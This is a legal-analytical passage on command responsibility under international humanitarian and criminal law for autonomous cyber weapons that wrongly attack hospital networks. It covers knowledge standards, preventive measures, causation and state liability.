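In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) reviewed psychological research to see whether it supports applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Some of it suggests that people readily treat machines as teammates. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their PackBot robots, gave them battlefield promotions, risked their own lives to protect them and mourned their loss.

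People also seem willing to blame a commander for what a machine does. Oimann and Salatino describe an experiment by Kneer and Christen in which participants in Japan, Germany and the United States considered a war crime committed by either a human pilot or an autonomous weapon. The Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases, while the Germans and Americans held him more responsible when he had sent the autonomous weapon. But they held the commander who had sent the weapon less responsible than a pilot who had committed the crime himself, so some of the blame the pilot would have received did not pass to the commander.

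Other research concerns how responsible commanders feel. In a 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Participants estimated the time between an action and its result, which people tend to perceive as shorter when they feel that they caused the result. Participants had a weaker sense of having caused the shock when they commanded it than when they gave it themselves, and when they followed orders than when they chose freely.

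In a 2021 study, the same research group found less empathy-related brain activity in people who freely chose which orders to give than in people who freely chose their own actions. However, commanders rated themselves as more responsible when giving orders to a robot than to a human.

Oimann and Salatino conclude that this evidence raises practical concerns but does not rule out command responsibility for autonomous weapons. Commanders may not feel responsible for their soldiers' crimes either, but the law holds them responsible partly to make them supervise properly. Oimann and Salatino also worry that treating machines as subordinates could encourage commanders to use them as scapegoats.

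The evidence helps predict how commanders and the public might react to such a rule, but it cannot show whether a weapon is a subordinate in law. A soldier's affection for a robot does not give the robot mens rea. In one study, staff at the Dutch defence ministry tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but Spadaro denies that this makes the weapon legally equivalent to a soldier.

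### Other routes to responsibility

If courts decide that a weapon cannot be a subordinate, there are several other ways to hold someone responsible.

**The operator's superior.** A court could treat the weapon as a tool and its human operator as the subordinate. Spadaro and Coco both accept that a commander can be liable for failing to prevent or repress war crimes that an operator commits with an autonomous weapon. The court would then assess the commander's control over the operator, so the case law on disobedient soldiers would apply directly.

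But this would probably not lead to a conviction in version B. Suppose an operator launched the weapon on the commander's orders, believing it would attack only the brigade's servers. The operator did not intend to attack a hospital or know that the weapon would do so, so there was no war crime for the commander to prevent. The result could be different if the operator knew the weapon was about to attack a hospital and let it continue, or launched it again after learning of the error.

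The commander could also be directly liable as a perpetrator, but probably not at the ICC. Bo notes that accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the humans involved had neither intent nor knowledge, and version B, as described, is such an accident.

Some courts may accept less than intent or knowledge. Additional Protocol I prohibits wilful attacks on civilians. The Red Cross's commentary takes "wilful" to include recklessness, where the attacker is not certain of harming civilians but accepts the possibility, and the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this approach. Coco applies it to a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for combatants but still sends it into a city, where it destroys a school. The general could be liable as a perpetrator under this standard, and the prosecution would not have to show that the weapon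 was his subordinate.

The same could be true in version B if the commander knew that the weapon sometimes confused hospital servers with military ones and accepted the risk. A commander who carelessly failed to consider that possibility would not be guilty under either standard.

Coco also suggests that people may be liable as perpetrators if they have a duty to stop an AI system, realise that it is causing unlawful harm and deliberately let it continue. This could apply to a commander who watches the weapon shut down one hospital ward after another and chooses not to use a working override. Rejecting the subordinate analogy would therefore matter less for this commander than for one who could have stopped the weapon but negligently failed to notice what it was doing, because command responsibility is the main doctrine that makes such negligence a crime.

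A state can be responsible for violating IHL even if no individual is guilty of a crime. For example, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Spadaro notes that failing to take these precautions is not in itself an international crime, but can make the state responsible.

In version B, the state where the hospital is located could argue that the attacker should have checked its network map or confined the weapon to a smaller part of the network. That argument would be weaker if the attacker had taken every feasible precaution and the weapon had still made a mistake nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

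Another option, which Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016), is to hold states accountable for serious violations of international humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer usually has to pay compensation. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which caused many accidents and encouraged the development of modern tort law.

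Liability for war torts would suit version B better than criminal law does. The state that used the weapon would have to answer for the harm to the hospital's patients, and nobody would have to prove what the commander knew or that the weapon was a subordinate. This liability would not punish a careless commander, but a state that had to pay for such mistakes would have a reason to discipline its officers and demand safer weapons. States have not adopted a treaty creating war torts, so for now the patients would have to rely on the ordinary rules of state responsibility.

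## What a commander must know and do about errors

A commander who can stop a weapon is not guilty merely because the weapon makes a mistake. Suppose a court accepts that the commander in version B had effective control when the weapon shut down the hospital's servers, and that the shutdown was an underlying crime. The prosecution would still have to prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and did too little to prevent or repress it.

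### Three standards of knowledge

**Actual knowledge** means the commander was aware of the crimes. Prosecutors can prove it directly, for example with a message the commander sent, or from circumstances such as the number of crimes, how long they went on and where the commander was at the time. A court can infer knowledge from circumstances only if no other conclusion is reasonable.

**"Had reason to know"** is the alternative to actual knowledge in the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. It applies when a commander had information that would have put him on notice of his subordinates' crimes. The information can be general, and courts consider it as a whole.

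"Should have known", the alternative in Article 28, is stricter. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in *Bemba* held that it requires commanders to find out what their forces are doing, even if no information has reached them. A commander who negligently fails to do so can be liable. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on this decision because the trial judges did not address the question.

Suppose the weapon in version B tends to confuse hospital servers with military ones. A commander who has read the engineers' report knows about the defect. A commander who received the report but did not open it had reason to know. If the commander never asked for tests, so no report exists, only the ICC's standard is likely to apply. Even the commander who read the report does not necessarily have actual knowledge of a crime, because knowing about the defect is different from knowing that the weapon is about to attack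 a hospital.

Article 28 is more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A contractor who controls a weapon's programming would therefore be better off if a court treated him as a civilian superior rather than a de facto military commander.

### The Tallinn Manual and the prosecutor's policy

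Rule 85 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, covers the criminal responsibility of commanders and superiors. Buchan and Tsagourias quote the rule's commentary, under which technical complexity alone does not relieve commanders of responsibility, and a negligent failure to understand an operation never justifies ignorance of it. But commanders only have to know what a reasonable commander in their position would have known.

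The manual is not binding, since it records only the opinions of two groups of experts. The rule on commanders comes from rule 24 of the first edition. In January 2026, Chatham House described a third edition as forthcoming.

In its draft policy of March 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor said that the commander of a military cyber unit can be responsible for war crimes that subordinates commit by cyber means, if the commander meets the mens rea requirements. It added that digital communications may help prove what a superior knew. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the court, asked the Office to explain how command responsibility applies when an AI system is semi-autonomous or opaque. ASIL's summary of the final policy of December 2025 mentions no rule for commanders.

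The final policy describes one way of giving notice. According to an extract in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute serious international crimes* (2025), the Office may contact a company if it has reason to believe that the company or its staff are involved in cyber-enabled crimes, to make sure they are aware of the allegation. Once contacted, the managers of a firm that maintains a cyber weapon could hardly claim ignorance.

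### What the weapon reports

A weapon's own reports may be the best evidence of what its commander knew. The table shows how the three standards apply to four kinds of report.

| Report | Actual knowledge | Had reason to know | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, correctly identifying a hospital | Yes, if there was time to read it | Yes, if there was time to read it | Yes, if there was time to read it |
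| Before the attack, wrongly identifying the hospital's servers as the brigade's | No | Only if other details suggest a hospital | Yes, if a reasonable check would have exposed the error |
| After the attack, showing that it hit a hospital | Yes, but too late to prevent it | Yes, but too late to prevent it | Yes, but too late to prevent it |
| Unintelligible, or too long to read | No | Probably not | Possibly, if the commander could have insisted on usable reports |

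Buchan and Tsagourias consider a weapon that reports its selected targets to its commander before attacking. If the weapon then attacks a civilian network, they think a court can infer that the commander knew a crime was about to happen. That inference is reasonable if the report shows that the network is civilian. In version B, however, the report would be false, and a commander who believed it would not know about the crime.

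Under the ICC's standard, the commander also has to scrutinise the report. If it lists machine names such as "pharmacy" and "ward 3", a reasonable commander with an hour to review it would ask why a logistics unit has machines with those names, but one with two seconds would not have time to ask. Buchan and Tsagourias add that a weapon may attack within nanoseconds of reporting, which makes it difficult to conclude that the commander must have known.

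Article 28 refers to knowledge that forces "were committing or about to commit" crimes, so it is unclear whether it covers a commander who learns of a crime only from a report after the attack. Buchan and Tsagourias include past crimes in their summary of the requirement. This makes sense, because the duty to submit crimes to the authorities would otherwise have little purpose.

### From the first test to the second error

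Suppose the weapon in version B makes three mistakes. In January, during an exercise, it classifies a mock clinic's servers as military. In March, it shuts down a real hospital's servers. In April, its operator launches it again with the commander's approval, and it shuts down a second hospital's servers.

A commander is not liable for a crime if nobody has committed one. But Buchan and Tsagourias argue that if a weapon mistakes a civilian network for a military one during training, the commander should have known that crimes had occurred or were about to occur.

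This is too strict as a general rule. Almost every classifier makes some mistakes in testing, so commanders would be on notice about almost every weapon. A court should also consider how often the weapon made the mistake and whether the real target network contains similar machines. Here the warning is serious, because the exercise exposed a problem with medical servers and the brigade may share a network with a hospital. If the commander has the fault corrected, sees good results from new tests and reasonably concludes that the weapon is safe, Buchan and Tsagourias would not hold the commander liable if that conclusion turned out to be wrong.

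Under Spadaro's approach, neither the operator nor the commander is liable for a first malfunction that the operator did not intend or foresee. Chatham House reaches the same result for subordinates who cannot anticipate the effects of their cyber tools. It gives the example of an operator who has little time to approve a list of networks and no way to check how an AI program chose them.

Buchan and Tsagourias require only a wrongful act by the weapon, so on their view the commander could be liable in March. The January exercise would then be central to the case. If the commander ignored it, the prosecution could argue that the attack on the hospital was foreseeable.

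Spadaro writes that the first malfunction puts both the superior and the subordinate on notice. The superior must then prevent war crimes by anyone who operates, designs or programs the faulty weapon, and may have to withdraw it until engineers fix it. In this example, the commander instead approved another launch in April.

Spadaro still requires the operator to have the mental state for a war crime, which at the ICC usually means being virtually certain of the harm. An operator who knows that the weapon has hit one hospital knows that it might hit another, but not that it almost certainly will. Notice can therefore make the commander negligent without making the operator a war criminal, and Spadaro's approach then leads to no conviction. A court that accepts recklessness could convict the operator more easily, and then the commander for failing to prevent the crime.

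The size of the network may also matter. If a weapon wrongly flags each civilian host with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n civilian hosts is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 2 per cent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian host is about 87 per cent if the network has 100 of them, and effectively 100 per cent if it has 9,900. An operator who knows these figures knows that an attack on the larger network will almost certainly hit something civilian, even without knowing which machine. A court might still doubt that this amounts to intentionally directing an attack at civilian objects. The conduct may better fit another war crime, launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm to civilians, but the prosecution would have to prove that the expected harm was excessive.

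### Defect reports and missed updates

A commander may also learn from other people that a weapon is defective or behaves erratically. Buchan and Tsagourias mention technical reports, the media and cybersecurity companies as possible sources. Reports on a secret weapon will often come late, because outsiders can seldom study it before someone has used it. Symantec, for example, analysed Stuxnet only after it had spread.

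Information about a weapon's errors may exist within the commander's organisation without reaching the commander. Chatham House warns that in complex criminal networks, where different people write, sell and use malware, those in charge may understand only part of the operation, so even "should have known" can be hard to prove. A cyber command can have a similar problem if its test engineers and operators never talk to each other. But a military commander can require them to share what they know, so not knowing should be less of an excuse.

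Buchan and Tsagourias also discuss a commander who fails to install an available update that would help the weapon distinguish civilian networks from military ones. If the weapon then attacks a civilian network, they think a court could find that a reasonable commander should have known such an attack was more likely without the update.

How far a missing update counts against a commander depends partly on why it was missing. A commander who forgot about it for six months has a poor excuse, but one who spent two weeks checking it for new errors may have been wise. Buchan and Tsagourias recognise that automatic updates can also introduce errors. They would let commanders authorise these updates in advance, but only within limits that exclude any update that could make the weapon less able to comply with IHL.

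### Preventing and repressing errors

The trial judges in Bemba defined "necessary" measures under Article 28 as those appropriate for fulfilling the commander's duty, and "reasonable" measures as those within the commander's material power. The table pairs measures for soldiers, drawn from the ICC's rulings in Bemba, with equivalents for a weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias or Spadaro suggest several of these equivalents.

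| For soldiers | For a cyber weapon |
|---|---|
| Train them in IHL | Test the weapon on realistic networks, and train its operators to recognise malfunctions and deactivate it |
| Issue orders to prevent specific crimes | Block the addresses of known hospitals, and limit the weapon's area, running time and degree of automation |
| Obtain reports on whether operations were lawful | Supervise the weapon, and check its logs against what actually happened |
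| Postpone an operation | Delay the launch until engineers have fixed a known fault |
| Suspend or redeploy violent soldiers | Withdraw every copy of the faulty version |
| Insist that a higher authority act | Refer the fault to the military cyber command |

Once the commander learns that the weapon is attacking a hospital, or is about to, the right measure depends mainly on how much time there is to act. Buchan and Tsagourias expect the commander to have the weapon recoded, or to deactivate it if recoding would not prevent the crime. Recoding is usually too slow during an attack, so the commander will have to shut the weapon down. The commander must then have the fault patched before the weapon is used again.

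These measures do not have to succeed. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude from the Bemba appeal that flaws in a commander's response count against the commander only if they were serious and the commander knew about them and had the practical ability and authority to correct them. If engineers report that they have patched the weapon and tested it thoroughly, but the patch does not work, the commander has probably done enough, unless there was reason to doubt the report. A commander who ordered a patch and never asked whether anyone had installed it is in a weaker position.

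A commander who can reach a weapon only through an agent inside enemy territory could ask for the kind of allowance the appeal judges made for Bemba as a remote commander. But a weapon is sometimes remote by design. If the commander could easily have had a communication link or an automatic shutdown built in, a court should ask why the weapon was launched without one.

Buchan and Tsagourias think that warning the enemy may be necessary and reasonable when nobody can reach the weapon. If a commander objects that a warning would reveal the operation and let the enemy capture the weapon, the warning could be limited to telling the hospital which servers to disconnect, without explaining how the weapon works.

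The legal basis for a duty to warn is less clear. Buchan and Tsagourias define reasonable measures as those within the commander's effective control, but a commander who can only send a warning may not have effective control over the weapon. Article 28 would then impose no duty to warn. The duty under Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians is a better basis because it does not depend on effective control over a subordinate, although a breach is not in itself an international crime.

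### A commander who inherits a weapon

Buchan and Tsagourias say a new commander must act once they become aware of an inherited logic bomb, but the "should have known" standard could require more. A reasonable successor would ask on the first day what code the unit has left in other people's networks, what will activate it and who can switch it off. A successor who never asks could be liable even without knowing that the logic bomb exists. If the previous commander kept no records and nobody else in the unit knew about it, asking would not have revealed it and the successor should not be liable.

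An autonomous cyber weapon may attack a hospital before a change of command, and the new commander may find out only after taking over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the new commander must still repress the crime, for example by reprogramming or decommissioning the weapon. Their argument depends on treating command responsibility as neglect of duty. Rulings by the Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC on when a commander must have had control go against them, as does a decision by a US military tribunal at Nuremberg.

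The disagreement matters more if the successor retires the weapon but covers up what it did than if the weapon remains in use. If the successor launches the same weapon unrepaired and it hits another hospital, the prosecution can rely on the new attack, because the earlier one put the successor on notice.

### Whether the failure must cause the crime

Article 28 requires the crimes to result from the commander's failure, which the Yugoslavia tribunal did not require. The trial judges in Bemba did not settle what this requirement means, and the appeal judges disagreed about it. The trial judges thought it would be enough that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had exercised control properly, but they did not say that this was the only test. One of them, Judge Steiner, wrote separately that there must be a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes.

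Buchan and Tsagourias argue that effective control already includes causation, so a commander who could have prevented a crime and failed to do so is linked to it by that failure alone. In their example, the link exists when a commander detects a malfunction in the code and does not correct it. They cite the French text of Article 28, which holds commanders responsible when they have not exercised proper control, without any equivalent of the English phrase "as a result".

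This works well if correcting the malfunction would have saved the hospital, but it is less convincing if the hospital would have been attacked anyway. Suppose a commander ignores an update that would cut the share of civilian hosts the weapon wrongly flags from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the update introduces no new errors, it removes three-quarters of the old ones. The hospital's servers could still be among the remaining quarter, in which case the commander was careless but did not cause this attack by ignoring the update.

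Courts can usually only estimate what soldiers would have done under a better commander. With software, investigators may be able to run the weapon with and without the missed update on a copy of the hospital's network. If the updated version leaves the hospital alone, the prosecution has good evidence that the missed update caused the harm. If the updated version also attacks the hospital, the missed update did not cause the harm, although the commander may have failed in another way, such as by not supervising the weapon.

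### Errors nobody could foresee

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to know that a highly autonomous weapon is about to commit a crime, because nobody can anticipate every situation or every way the weapon might respond. But they write that a reasonable commander would not launch a weapon into an environment where the commander has no control over it, cannot reliably predict its behaviour or has not tested it. This suggests that a commander who could not foresee an error may still have been wrong to launch the weapon.

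The two points are compatible if "predict" does not mean predicting every error. A commander may not know which server a weapon will misclassify, but may know from tests roughly how often it makes mistakes, and know that it cannot leave a particular network. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly require commanders to understand a weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with IHL and that they can intervene if necessary.

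Taken literally, their description of a reasonable commander would also rule out every weapon that nobody can reach after launch, including one that can damage only a single type of military equipment. A more sensible standard would require better prediction and tighter limits when supervision is weak. A commander who can watch a weapon closely and stop it in time can accept more uncertainty about what it will do.

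"Should have known" is still hard to apply to a truly unpredictable weapon, because even a diligent commander could not have discovered that it was about to attack a particular hospital. The prosecution would have to rely on the commander's more general knowledge, such as that the weapon might attack almost anything. Spadaro warns against a negligence standard that always makes whoever is supposedly in control liable, because it would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault.

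Testing resolves part of this objection. A commander who skipped tests that would have revealed the error is at fault, and one who launched the weapon after tests showed it behaving erratically is more at fault. The hardest case is a weapon that performs well in good tests, then learns something in the field that leads it to attack a hospital. The commander could have prevented this by having engineers switch off learning before launch, or by recalling the weapon regularly for new tests.

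A commander who did neither may have been careless, but the prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable commander would have seen the danger. If it cannot, the armed forces may still be able to discipline the commander. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* notes that commanders who fail in their duties under IHL can face disciplinary as well as criminal liability.
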